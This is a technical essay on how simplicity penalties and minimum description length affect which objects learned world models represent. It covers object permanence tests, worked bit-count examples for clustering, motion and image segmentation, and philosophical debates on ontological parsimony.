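# How simplicity penalties shape which objects a learned world model posits

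## What does it mean for a world model to posit an object?

A world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to try out actions before taking them. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, express the idea as a probability distribution, which in words is

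$$P(\text{next state, next observation, reward} \mid \text{current state, action}).$$

The state is internal to the model, an observation might be a camera image, and training adjusts the numbers that determine the probabilities. Many researchers also use the term "world model" for models that only predict video, without actions or rewards.

Nothing in this formula refers to objects. The state could be a list of things with positions and colours, or a few hundred numbers with no obvious meaning. A model's ontology is the set of entities, and kinds of entity, that it uses to describe the world. A simplicity penalty, meaning any term in training or model selection that counts complexity against a model, can influence its ontology, including whether it represents a scene as one thing, several things, or no distinct things.

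Suppose a video a few seconds long shows a red ball rolling from left to right across a table, passing behind a blue box and coming out on the far side. At 64 by 64 pixels in colour, each frame is a list of 12,288 numbers, and the model has to predict the next frame from the earlier ones. While the ball is in the open, the model can do this without any notion of a ball, by copying the red patch and shifting it a little. When the ball is behind the box, there is no red patch to shift, so whatever the model gets right about the ball's return has to come from its state. The ball's position during those frames is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers and does not observe directly. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) treats object positions as latent variables, inferring them from the visible outlines and linking them from frame to frame.

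### Three ways for a model to contain the ball

An object is easiest to identify in a world model when it is a named variable in a program. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to write hundreds of short Python programs about the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each program encodes one regularity, such as what pressing LEFT does to the player's speed. The system multiplies the programs' predictions together, each raised to a learned weight, and drops programs whose weight falls too low. Its state is a list of objects with categories, bounding boxes and velocities, so the ball in Pong is an entry in that list. A separate object detector, which the researchers had to patch by hand for each game, supplied the objects, and the system learned how they behave.

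A mixture model can represent objects without naming them. It treats every pixel as the output of one of a few sources, each with its own parameters, and one source may come to account for the red pixels that move together. Neural networks extend this idea with slots, which are blocks of latent variables each meant to describe one object. The whole state at time $t$ is a set of slots, $s_t = \{\text{slot}_t^1, \dots, \text{slot}_t^N\}$. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes several kinds of slots. In the most general kind, all slots share one format and none is reserved for particular content, so any of them could represent the ball. Loci-Looped, a video model from *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023), gives each slot one code for shape and surface and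 another for location and size. A decoder draws each slot's object along with a mask and blends the drawings into a frame. Slots can stay empty when the scene has fewer objects than slots.

Many networks have neither names nor slots. If such a network represents a ball at all, it does so as a pattern spread over its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied a small recurrent network that models two discs colliding in a closed arena. Its state is 192 numbers, none of them set aside for either disc. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is much larger. Its encoder turns visible patches of video into vectors, and its predictor fills in vectors for the missing patches. To look for a ball in such a network, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes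 the activations as input and outputs "ball" or "no ball".

### Testing for the ball

None of these formats guarantees that the model posits a ball. A programmer can name a variable `ball` and never use it, a slot can cover a patch of table instead, and a probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use in its predictions. A workable test is whether the model predicts the ball's reappearance, keeps the ball's properties together, and lets someone change the ball in the model without changing the box.

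Whether a program predicts the reappearance depends on its code, not on what its variables are called. The program predicts when the ball will reappear if a rule keeps advancing the ball's position while it is out of sight. But if the list holds only what the detector returned for the current frame, the program doesn't represent the ball while it is behind the box.

Having slots does not establish that a model posits objects. Traub and colleagues tested three earlier models that divide scenes into components, and all three struggled with simple occlusions. Their own model, Loci-Looped, adds a gate to every slot. The slot's new state is $\alpha$ times the state read from the current frame plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the state the model had predicted, and training adds a small penalty whenever the gate opens. When $\alpha$ is zero, the slot runs on prediction alone, as it should while an object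 is hidden. Loci-Looped tracks objects through occlusion and anticipates their return, and Traub and colleagues report that it shows "signs of surprise" when an object fails to reappear where and when it should.

For networks without slots, the most direct evidence comes from *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Xie and Alanwar rendered pairs of clips that differ only in the region where a ball has gone out of sight. The ball is still there in one clip and has vanished in the other. They had V-JEPA 2's predictor fill in the region and checked which clip its output was closer to. For one version of the model, with the rest of the frame visible, the output was closer to the clip with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes at first, and in none of them about a quarter of a second later.

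After a box closed with a ball inside, a probe could still read the contents from the encoder's activations with 91 to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds tested. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The network therefore holds the information, but its predictions mostly don't use it, so by the standard of reappearance V-JEPA 2 mostly does not posit the hidden ball. However, the scenes were synthetic, and a faint trace of the ball did survive in the output. One version also kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers hid most of the surrounding frame too, as in the model's original training.

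Xie and Alanwar also taught the predictor the missing behaviour with only 3,000 further training steps on synthetic containers, which raised its score for a ball in a box from 5% to 100%. But the retrained predictor still filled in a hidden ball even when the end of the clip showed that the ball's path was empty, so it seems to have learned something more like a fixed assumption than a running record of where the ball is. A fair test therefore needs clips in which the ball really has gone.

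Video generators also have trouble with objects that are out of view. *MemoBench* (2026) uses clips in which the camera pans away from an object that is still changing and then returns. None of the ten models it covers reliably kept track of the object. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a gap in the training data and provides 1.5 million samples meant to fill it.

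A plain network may fail to keep an object's properties together. Greff and colleagues imagine a network with separate features for colour and for kind. A red apple and a green pear activate the features for red, green, apple and pear. A green apple and a red pear activate the same four, so the features don't record which colour goes with which fruit. The same problem can arise with the video. If we swap the colours, so that a blue ball rolls behind a red box, a model that has bound colour to shape will predict that a blue shape emerges, where before it predicted a red one. A program can store the colour in the ball's record, and a slot network can store it in the ball's slot. For a distributed network, we have to run the swap to find out whether the model has bound the two.

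Changing the ball alone is the strictest requirement. In a program one assigns a new value, and in a slot network one overwrites a slot. Liu and Chen had to search for a way to do it. They found that a single edit along four directions in the network's 192-number state could give one disc a new velocity. The network then ran for twelve steps without correction and stayed close enough to the intended path to pass their tests. When they applied the same method to a disc's position, it failed the controls for specificity. Each disc's velocity can therefore be edited, but as far as this method can show, its position cannot. The network's task was also easier because its inputs were already the positions and velocities of two separate discs, so it didn't have to find the discs in pixels.

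An edit to the ball should later move the box if the ball's new path runs into it. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to distinguish what an action should affect from what it should leave unchanged. It runs one saved simulator state forward under two different actions and has separate losses for what the action changed, where it entered, where its effect can travel and what must stay the same. The method identified the object the action directly touched in at least 99.95% of test cases. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, likewise says that any model claimed to be controllable must make the requested change while unrelated parts of the state carry on as before.

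### Splitting and merging

Suppose the ball has a white stripe. A model with one slot for the stripe and another for the red remainder has split the ball. So has a model that puts the ball in one slot before it passes the box and in a new slot afterward. A model that uses a single slot for both the ball and the box has merged them. In general, a model splits an object when it represents it as several objects, and merges objects when it represents them as one, where people's judgments or a dataset's labels determine what counts as one object. In computer vision, splitting and merging are also called over-segmentation and under-segmentation.

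Both terms need a reference standard, because the pixels do not supply one. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, point out that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces, and that training a model to reconstruct its input favours none of these. The right division can also depend on the task. Greff and colleagues note that it helps to treat a stack of chairs as one object when moving it to another room, but not when counting the chairs. They look to prediction for a general principle, by which a good object has strong internal regularities and depends little on its surroundings. This principle still allows a range of acceptable trade-offs rather than a single best division.

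In practice, researchers decide which objects a model should find by using human judgement, a dataset's labels or, for synthetic video, the process that generated the data. These standards can disagree about the ball and the box. A simulator might store the box as six panels that always move together, while viewers will see one box and an annotator told to outline parts will mark the lid separately. A model that uses one slot for the whole box matches what viewers see but merges six of the simulator's objects. Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli (2024) found in *Unsupervised Object Discovery* that researchers still did not agree on how to define the task of finding objects without labels.

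A model's objects can be useful even when they don't match human labels. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built a network that first finds object slots and then finds part slots inside them. On a dataset with annotated parts, it located only 2.21% of the parts, counting a match when the predicted and annotated regions overlapped by at least half. Yet a language model given the part slots correctly answered 48.63% of questions about a separate set of images, a small gain over 47.45% with ordinary object slots.

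### Why the choice of objects matters

A bad division of the scene into objects hurts prediction first. If one slot holds both the ball and the box and gives them a shared motion, the model will tend to predict that the box moves when the ball rolls. If the stripe on the ball has its own slot, the model has to learn separately that the stripe moves with the ball.

The main appeal of a world model that posits objects is that it can handle new combinations of them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues took the programs written for ordinary Pong and used them, with no new demonstration, on a version with three balls and three opponents. The programs carried over because their rules apply to balls and paddles in general. The agent lost by about 14 points on average, close to its 12-point deficit in ordinary Pong. A standard reinforcement-learning method, given 100,000 steps of practice, lost the new version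 by about 19. Since all of these scores are losses, the result is better evidence that the knowledge transfers than that the agent plays well.

The division also matters to people who want to read or instruct the model. In the instruction "Pick up the ball", "the ball" has to refer to something in the model's state, and a merged ball-and-box object does not provide a separate ball. *One Life to Learn* (2025) gives this as a reason to write world models as code, which people can read, edit and verify. Its model returns probabilities for the attributes of individual entities, such as the position of a particular zombie in a game.

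As of 2026, these advantages have not made object-based models dominant. Zidan and colleagues list them as one of six families of representation. They credit slots with generalising better to new configurations of objects and being easier to interpret, but note two drawbacks. The computation needed to model interactions grows with the square of the number of objects, and the approach assumes that the world divides cleanly into discrete entities. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) tested a slot-based planner on two simulated robot tasks, where it roughly matched the undivided model it was built from. The paper calls the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes a major barrier to wider use. In the experiments of Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, image features with no grouping into slots scored 49.28% on the same question-answering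 task, higher than every slot-based variant. The case for slots currently rests more on generalisation to new configurations and ease of interpretation than on accuracy.

### The price of an object

A simplicity penalty counts against including a ball in the model. It can be a limit on the number of slots, a cap on how much information each slot may carry, or a preference for shorter programs. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data with the model's help. A ball variable lengthens the description of the model and, if it predicts well, shortens the description of the frames. The marginal likelihood expresses a related trade-off in probabilities. It is the probability a model gives the data, averaged over its parameters under the prior, which is the weighting of parameter values before any data arrive. A model with a ball has extra parameters for the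 ball's starting position and speed, and most settings of those parameters predict the wrong video. The settings that get the ball's path right have to raise the average enough to make up for the others.

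## When does one more object shorten the description?

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, chooses the model with the smallest total

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model}),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. Imagine a sender who has the video of the rolling ball and a receiver who doesn't. The sender transmits a model, and then whatever else the receiver needs to rebuild the frames. This scheme is a two-part code. In the formal version in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), parameters that take more bits to state must bring a correspondingly larger reduction in the second part.

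### What things cost in bits

An outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. For example, three binary digits can name any of eight equally likely outcomes, and $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$. When some outcomes are more common than others, the sender wants short codewords for the common ones. The supply of short codewords is limited because the receiver has to know where each codeword stops, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. If "0" is a codeword, every other codeword has to start with 1, so "0" uses up half the supply. A codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the supply. The average message is shortest when each outcome's share equals its probability, and solving $2^{-\ell} = p$ gives $\ell = -\log_2 p$. If one model gives the next frame a probability of 1/4 and another gives it 1/1,024, the first model needs 8 fewer bits to encode that frame.

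Leclerc (1989), in *Constructing simple stable descriptions for image partitioning*, pointed out that it is enough to calculate how many bits the best code would take, without building the code. A model description of $L$ bits corresponds to a prior probability of $2^{-L}$, so minimising the total length is the same as choosing the most probable model given the data. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) also states this equivalence.

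A parameter such as an object's average brightness could have endless decimal places, so the sender has to round it. Take the mean of a bell curve with unit variance, fitted to $n$ data points. Rounding the mean by an amount $\delta$ makes the data cost $n\delta^2/(2\ln 2)$ more bits. If the permitted values lie a distance $w$ apart across a range $R$, stating one of them takes $\log_2(R/w)$ bits, and rounding costs $nw^2/(24 \ln 2)$ bits on average. The sum is smallest at $w = \sqrt{12/n}$. Rounding then costs 0.72 bits, and stating the parameter costs

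$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n + \log_2 R - 1.79 \text{ bits}.$$

Only the first term grows with the data, so the usual approximation is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter, where $n$ is the number of data points. This is 3.3 bits for 100 points, and it grows by one bit each time the data quadruple, because more data justify a more precise value, which takes more bits to write down.

### One cluster or two

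Suppose half of $n$ brightness measurements come from one surface, whose values follow a bell curve with unit variance, and half come from another, whose curve is identical but centred a distance $d$ away. A one-object model fits a single wide curve. Each centre lies $d/2$ from the overall mean, so this curve has variance $1 + d^2/4$. A two-object model fits a narrow curve to each half. Describing a value with a bell curve of variance $v$ takes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 v$ bits plus a constant, the same for both models, so the narrow curves save $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + d^2/4)$ bits per point.

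The second object adds two costs. The receiver has to know which curve each point belongs to, and with equal halves that label costs 1 bit a point. The two-object model also has five parameters (two means, two variances and the share of points in each cluster) where the one-object model has two. The three extra parameters cost $1.5\log_2 n$ bits. Two objects therefore give the shorter description when

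$$n\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{d^2}{4}\right) - 1\right] > 1.5\log_2 n.$$

At $d = 6$ the narrow curves save 1.66 bits per point. Subtracting the 1-bit label leaves 0.66 bits, which is enough to offset the extra parameters once there are about 6 points. At $d = 4$ only 0.16 bits remain, so it takes about 54 points. Below $d = \sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46, the label uses more bits than the narrow curves save, so more data only adds to the loss.

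That last result depends on the code. The receiver needs only the brightness values, so the sender can leave out the labels and encode each value using the average of the probabilities that the two curves assign to it. This average is never exactly a bell curve when the centres differ, so it always fits the data a little better than the single wide curve does. With enough data, the better fit saves enough bits to offset those needed for the three extra parameters. The break-even points are as follows.

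| Distance $d$ | Saved by narrow curves, bits a point | Points needed with labels | Points needed when averaging over labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 54 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | never | 114 |
| 2 | 0.50 | never | about 1,075 |

At $d = 6$ the codes agree because a point's brightness nearly always identifies its source. At $d = 2$ a histogram of all the points has a single hump, yet the averaging code is still shorter with two objects once there are about a thousand points. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the simple two-part version "crude" and explains why practical work needs refined versions. Averaging over the parameters as well as the labels gives the marginal likelihood.

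The small numbers in the table are sensitive to assumptions. They are averages over possible samples, and they leave out the part of each parameter's description length that doesn't grow with $n$. If that part came to 3 bits for each of the three extra parameters, the break-even at $d = 6$ would move from 6 points to 25. The threshold of 3.46 also assumes that each label records the point's true source. If the sender instead labels each point by which side of the midpoint it falls on, the clusters are slightly narrower and the threshold drops to about 3.03.

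### Two patches, one motion

Parts of an object often differ in colour, and then their motion may be the best sign that they belong together. Suppose someone slides the blue box across the table for 20 frames, and a model follows two patches, the lid and the body. Stating how far a patch moved between frames takes 8 bits, so describing the two motions separately takes $2 \times 20 \times 8 = 320$ bits. If the patches always move together, one shared motion describes both in 160 bits, so merging them saves 160 bits.

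If the lid sometimes shifts on its own, the sender can keep the shared motion and list the exceptions. Each exception takes 8 bits for the lid's own displacement and $\log_2 20 = 4.3$ bits to identify the frame, or 12.3 bits in all. Twelve exceptions take 147.9 bits, so merging still gives the shorter description. Thirteen take 160.2 bits, which makes describing the motions separately shorter by a fraction of a bit.

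The sender could list those frames in fewer bits. One yes-or-no digit for each of the 20 frames takes 20 bits however many exceptions there are, and merging then gives the shorter description for up to 17 exceptions. If the sender instead states the number of exceptions and then identifies which set of that many frames they occupy, the limit rises to 18. If the lid comes off once and stays off, the sender need only name the frame in which it left, and merging is shorter even if the patches share only one displacement out of 20.

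The box behaves the same under each of these codes, but the number of motions in its shortest description changes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that two-part codes can be specified with considerable freedom, and here the choice of code determines whether the lid has its own motion. It's also doubtful that "one shared motion with 18 exceptions" posits one object in any useful sense. The code saves bits because two displacements happened to match exactly. That is a real regularity, but most people would describe it as two things that moved together twice.

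Recent work on 3D video shows how grouping by motion differs from grouping by object. *DynMF2* (2026) uses a few rigid motions to explain the paths of many points through a scene, assigning each point to exactly one motion. In a street scene with a truck, its merging step combined seven pieces of the background into one motion and left the vehicles with their own. In a scene with a teddy bear, its splitting step separated the right leg from the body. The leg does move separately, but people would still count the bear as one object. *RICOLA* (2026) also notes that a single jointed object can contain several rigid motions, and it deliberately groups by motion rather than by object. Conversely, when a robot arm holds a tool, two objects share one motion.

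### Dividing images by counting bits

Researchers have used description length to divide photographs into regions since the 1980s. The labels from the first example take far fewer bits in an image, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same region. For a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, labelling every pixel separately would take about 1,890 bits, even with a code that takes advantage of the patch's small size. Tracing the patch's outline takes at most 172 bits, with 12 to name a starting pixel and no more than 2 for each of the 80 steps.

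Leclerc's simplest method treats an image as flat patches of brightness plus random noise, and chooses the patches that minimise

$$a\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - u_i}{\sigma}\right)^2 + b \times (\text{total length of boundaries}).$$

Here $z_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $u_i$ is the brightness of its patch and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The constant $a = 1/(2\ln 2)$, about 0.72, converts squared errors into bits. An outline that follows the edges of pixels can go straight on, left or right at each step, so each step takes at least $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Leclerc set $b$ between 1.58 and about 2, which also covers a share of the bits needed to state each patch's brightness and starting point.

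Suppose a square patch is $s$ pixels wide and differs from a large background by $c$ times the noise. By this formula, giving the patch its own region saves about $0.72c^2s^2$ bits but, with $b = 2$, adds $8s$ bits for the outline. The extra region therefore shortens the description when $s$ exceeds about $11/c^2$. A patch whose contrast equals the noise must be 12 pixels wide, while one with twice that contrast needs only 3. A small, faint object therefore merges into its background even when the model is exactly right about how the image arose.

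Finding the best division is hard because the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Leclerc started with a smoothed version of the objective that has only one minimum, and followed that minimum as the smoothing decreased. On one-dimensional signals, where an exact search is feasible, this method almost always came within 2 to 3% of the lowest possible value of the objective.

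The evidence in Leclerc's paper is a set of example images, with no benchmark. In synthetic images, the method still found two regions when the noise was twice the contrast, and it found no boundaries in pure noise. A photograph of a face is a more informative example. When the code could describe the brightness inside a region only as a flat or evenly sloping surface, the method put spurious boundaries across the cheeks and chin, where the shading curves. Allowing curved surfaces made each region's description more complicated but removed those boundaries, so the face needed fewer regions.

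Leclerc distinguished this task from finding objects. The method looks for regions of coherent brightness, which are a first approximation to the things in the scene.

Zhu and Yuille (1996), in *Region competition*, gave the approach a more general form. Their objective is

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{\mu}{2}\,(\text{boundary length of } R_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{pixels in } R_i} \log P(\text{pixel} \mid \alpha_i) \;+\; \lambda\right].$$

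The first term is the code length for the outline of region $R_i$, halved because two regions share each boundary. The second is the code length for the region's pixels under its own probability model, which has parameters $\alpha_i$. The last term, $\lambda$, is a fixed amount added for each region. A pixel on the border between two regions goes to the one whose model gives it the higher probability, unless the move would lengthen the boundary too much. Merging two regions removes one $\lambda$ and the boundary between them, so it shortens the description if a single model can describe both sets of pixels nearly as well. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach a local minimum, a division that no small change improves, but a quite different division might still give a shorter description.

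*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) criticises Zhu and Yuille's work for treating compression as a trick for getting good segmentations. They showed segmentations of a few images but never reported how far their code compressed anything. Their code also seems to use more bits than necessary on outlines, since the corners of a polygon are enough to specify it, however long its sides. The essay questions whether regions are a good way to describe images. *SEEC* (2025) offers some evidence that they are. It segments an image, uses different probability models for different parts, and reports state-of-the-art lossless compression. That supports regions as a tool for compression, but it doesn't show that the regions in the shortest code would match those a person would choose.

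### How well the regions match people's

The best benchmark evidence on that question comes from Mobahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *Segmentation of Natural Images by Texture and Boundary Compression*. Their code describes each region by its texture. It cuts the region into small square windows, summarises each window by $D = 8$ numbers and fits a bell curve to them. A region $R$ of $N$ pixels holds $m = N/w^2$ windows that are $w$ pixels wide, and its texture costs

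$$L(R) = \frac{m}{2}\,V + \frac{D}{2}\left[V + \log_2\!\left(1 + \|\mu\|^2/\varepsilon^2\right)\right].$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ describe the fitted curve, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the lossy code tolerates. $V = \log_2\det(I + D\,\Sigma/\varepsilon^2)$ is larger when the windows differ more from one another. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the region's windows, and the second is the number needed to encode its model. The objective is the sum of $L(R_i) + \frac{1}{2}B(R_i)$ over all regions, where $B(R_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the region's outline.

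A plain code for outlines would use 3 bits per step, enough for eight directions. Mobahi and colleagues instead encode changes of direction, with probabilities taken from outlines that people drew. Going straight has probability 0.585 and takes 0.77 bits, while a right-angle turn in one direction has probability 0.020 and takes 5.6 bits. A typical human-drawn outline takes about 1.65 bits per step, and a jagged one takes many more.

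The algorithm starts with roughly 200 small fragments. At each step it merges the neighbouring pair that saves the most bits, and it stops when no merge saves any. Merging two patches of the same grass removes one texture model and one stretch of outline. Merging grass with sky makes $\Sigma$ much larger, so every window takes more bits to encode. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the same greedy procedure for clustering data in general.

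Mobahi and colleagues tested the method on 100 photographs from the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset, which has about five human segmentations per image. They scored people the same way, by comparing each person's segmentation with the others.

| Measure | People | Mobahi and colleagues | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which pixels belong together (higher is better) | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
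| Information by which two segmentations differ (lower is better) | 1.163 | 1.705 | 1.715 |
| Average displacement of boundaries (lower is better) | 7.983 | 12.681 | 10.954 |
| Accuracy of boundaries, F-measure (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.647 | 0.706 |

In 2011, counting bits gave the best regions by a narrow margin and the second-best boundaries, behind a method designed around contours. Counting bits still scored well below the agreement between people on every measure.

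The method also relies on human judgement. The tolerated error $\varepsilon$ controls how coarse the segmentation is, and no single value suits every photograph. Mobahi and colleagues therefore trained a regression on images that people had segmented, and used it to predict a good $\varepsilon$ for each new image. Boundary accuracy fell from 0.647 to 0.545 when they used one fixed value instead, but only to 0.638 when they disabled the special code for outlines. The number of regions therefore depends heavily on a setting that the principle of shortest description does not determine, and the method matches human segmentations partly because that setting was fitted to them.

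The failures follow from what the code can express. A camouflaged animal has nearly the same texture as its surroundings, so the shortest description tends to merge the two. Mobahi and colleagues suggest that people do better because they recognise the animal's overall shape from experience. A shadow makes one surface look like two textures, and the code has no short way to express "the same surface in less light", so it splits the surface. It also splits patterns of lines into too many pieces, because bell curves describe them badly. Thin parts such as a spider's legs cause trouble because the windows barely fit inside them.

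### Compression and objects since 2025

Recent work still uses these codes, though often to find something other than physical objects. *Parameter-free Video Segmentation for Vision and Language Understanding* (2025) divides long videos into scenes. It describes each frame by a vector and each scene by a bell curve over its vectors, much like the clusters in the first example, and includes the bits for the means and covariances in the total. Each scene is an unbroken stretch of video, so the sender doesn't have to label every frame, and an exact or nearly exact search becomes practical. Nobody has to set the number of scenes in advance.

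*MADIL* (2025) comes closer to a model with explicit parts. It works on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer, from a few pairs of coloured grids, the rule that turns one grid into the other. The system searches for a pair of models, one for the input grids and one for the output grids, that together compress the examples best. The paper reports efficient search as the main advantage. However, the number of ways to break a grid into parts grows rapidly with the size of the model, and because the system learns the two models separately, it can miss a part that appears in both.

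Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a theory that assigns new experience to whichever concept can describe it in the fewest bits. As this repeats, concepts grow, shrink, split and merge. Hu defines "excess information" as the extra bits needed to describe experience as separate parts instead of as a whole, and treats a division as natural when the excess is small. The theory measures description length by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. No procedure can compute this length in general, so any application has to rely on the upper bounds that real compressors provide.

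*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) gives a different reason to expect objects from compression. Objects recur across photographs, so a code that minimises average length over a whole collection should come to represent them. Both worked examples above considered a single scene, so each new object had to save more bits in that scene than its own description added. If the red ball appears in a thousand videos, the model can describe its colour and shape once and refer back to that description each time, which spreads the added bits over all the videos. The paper does not test this expectation on trained models.

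## Does a simpler theory contain fewer objects?

A simpler theory doesn't always contain fewer objects. A penalty on description length can favour a model with more objects, because extra objects sometimes allow shorter laws. "Simpler" can also refer to at least six different counts, and lowering one doesn't always lower the others. The table gives an example of each. Its last two columns apply the counts to a model of identical balls scattered over a tabletop of 64 by 64 squares. The balls have the same weight, bounciness and friction, and any two can collide.

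| What the penalty counts | Example of a simpler choice | 10 balls | 20 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual entities | One unseen planet, not two | 10 | 20 |
| Kinds of entity | Matter alone, not matter and minds | 1 | 1 |
| Free parameters | Circular orbits, not elliptical ones | 3 | 3 |
| Length of the program that states the laws | One collision rule for all balls, not one per colour | one program | the same program |
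| Bits stored about the current scene | Balls in a neat row, not scattered | 120 (12 per position) | 240 |
| Interactions between parts | Each ball can hit only its neighbours, not every other ball | 45 pairs | 190 pairs |

Doubling the number of balls doubles two of these counts, quadruples the number of interactions and doesn't change the other three. This is why the Pong programs of Piriyakulkij and colleagues could handle three balls without getting longer. The number of parameters can also grow while the number of things stays fixed. An ellipse takes more numbers to specify than a circle, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry points out, a theory with elliptical orbits doesn't posit more things than one with circular orbits.

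### Small worlds and short laws

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A theory has ontological parsimony if it posits few entities, or few kinds of them. It has syntactic simplicity, or elegance, if its basic principles are few and concise. Improving one often worsens the other. When astronomers posited Neptune, for example, they added a planet to their theory to avoid complicating the laws of motion.

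The case for parsimony is clearest when an object, such as a unicorn, doesn't improve a theory's predictions. Dropping unicorns then makes the theory simpler and leaves fewer objects in the world it describes. Quantum mechanics plus unicorns also can't be more probable than quantum mechanics alone. But as the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out, this probability argument only supports saying nothing about unicorns, not claiming that there are none.

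Elegance has the advantage of being measurable, at least once people agree on a language. Counting kinds requires deciding what a kind is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a new arrangement of known particles is a new kind of thing, and whether a new species of spider should count as much as a new form of matter. Elegance has a similar weakness, because a theory's length can depend on the language it is written in.

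### Counting kinds and counting individuals

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis accepted that a good theory posits few kinds of thing. He did not apply the same standard to the number of individual things: "I recognise no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony." On his view, a theory with a billion electrons is no worse than one with ten.

Cosmology supports Lewis well. Jansson and Tallant (2017), in *Quantitative Parsimony: Probably for the Better*, quote the philosopher of physics David Wallace, who observes that physicists don't judge a cosmological theory by how many galaxies it contains. They also imagine two theories that differ only in when the universe ends. The universe that ends sooner contains fewer particles over its lifetime, yet that seems to be no reason to believe in it. Kinds plausibly deserve different treatment because a new kind,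 unlike one more electron, usually brings a new mechanism, and scientists have grounds for caution about new mechanisms.

Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, uses an example from the history of physics to argue against Lewis. In beta decay an atomic nucleus emits an electron, and physicists in the 1920s and 1930s found that some energy went missing, along with half a unit of a property called spin. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried them off, and Enrico Fermi developed the idea and named the particle the neutrino. Two particles, each carrying half the missing energy and spin, would have explained the same measurements, as would seventeen million particles with smaller shares. Every version adds one new kind of particle, so if the number of individuals didn't matter, Pauli and Fermi should have suspended judgement about how many there were. Nolan thinks they were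 right to settle on one.

Nolan finds the same pattern in chemistry. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, and Amedeo Avogadro concluded that each oxygen molecule splits in two. Molecules of two atoms, four atoms, or any larger even number would fit this result, and Avogadro chose the smallest number.

A ban on idle entities would not give these verdicts, because every neutrino in the theory with seventeen million neutrinos carries a share of the missing energy. Nolan counts the members of each kind separately instead of minimising the total number of objects, because anyone who believes in infinitely many numbers already has an infinite total, which a few million neutrinos would not change. Jansson and Tallant reply that counting by kind still fails in an infinite universe, which would contain infinitely many neutrinos whether each decay emitted one or ten.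 They therefore compare only rival explanations of the same event.

Nolan left open why fewer should be better. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, answers that a theory with fewer objects explains more. Suppose each decay emits ten neutrinos, each with a spin of 1/20. Physicists would then have to explain why no experiment had ever found a missing spin of 1/20 or 9/20. They could add a law that neutrinos always come in tens, but this would make the theory longer, and the one-neutrino theory doesn't need such a law. Baker adds that if physicists had already accepted particles of both spins, the preference for a single neutrino would be much weaker and might disappear.

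Baker's argument covers only identical objects whose contributions add up, so it doesn't apply to planets, which differ in mass and whose pulls can cancel. Jansson and Tallant point out that two unseen planets could have disturbed Uranus the way one would only if their masses and orbits happened to produce the same combined pull. Nothing in the known physics made that likely, so the two-planet theory was less probable than the one-planet theory.

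In both arguments, the larger number is worse only because it requires an extra law or a coincidence. So Nolan can be right about which theory to prefer even if Lewis is right that the number alone doesn't matter. This distinction is important for a penalty measured in bits, because writing down an arbitrary number near seventeen million takes about 24 bits once, whereas a penalty on each individual would apply seventeen million times.

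### Solomonoff's prior

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that depends only on program length. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a stream of observations, and a program of $L$ bits has weight $2^{-L}$, the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

To make a prediction from past observations $x$, let $W(x)$ be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is

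$$\frac{W(x1)}{W(x0)+W(x1)},$$

where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1. Programs that have already printed something false drop out, and short programs dominate among the rest. This is the trade-off of a two-part code, with every possible program allowed as a model. Solomonoff regarded the scheme as a "Gold Standard" for learning from data, even though nobody can compute the weights exactly.

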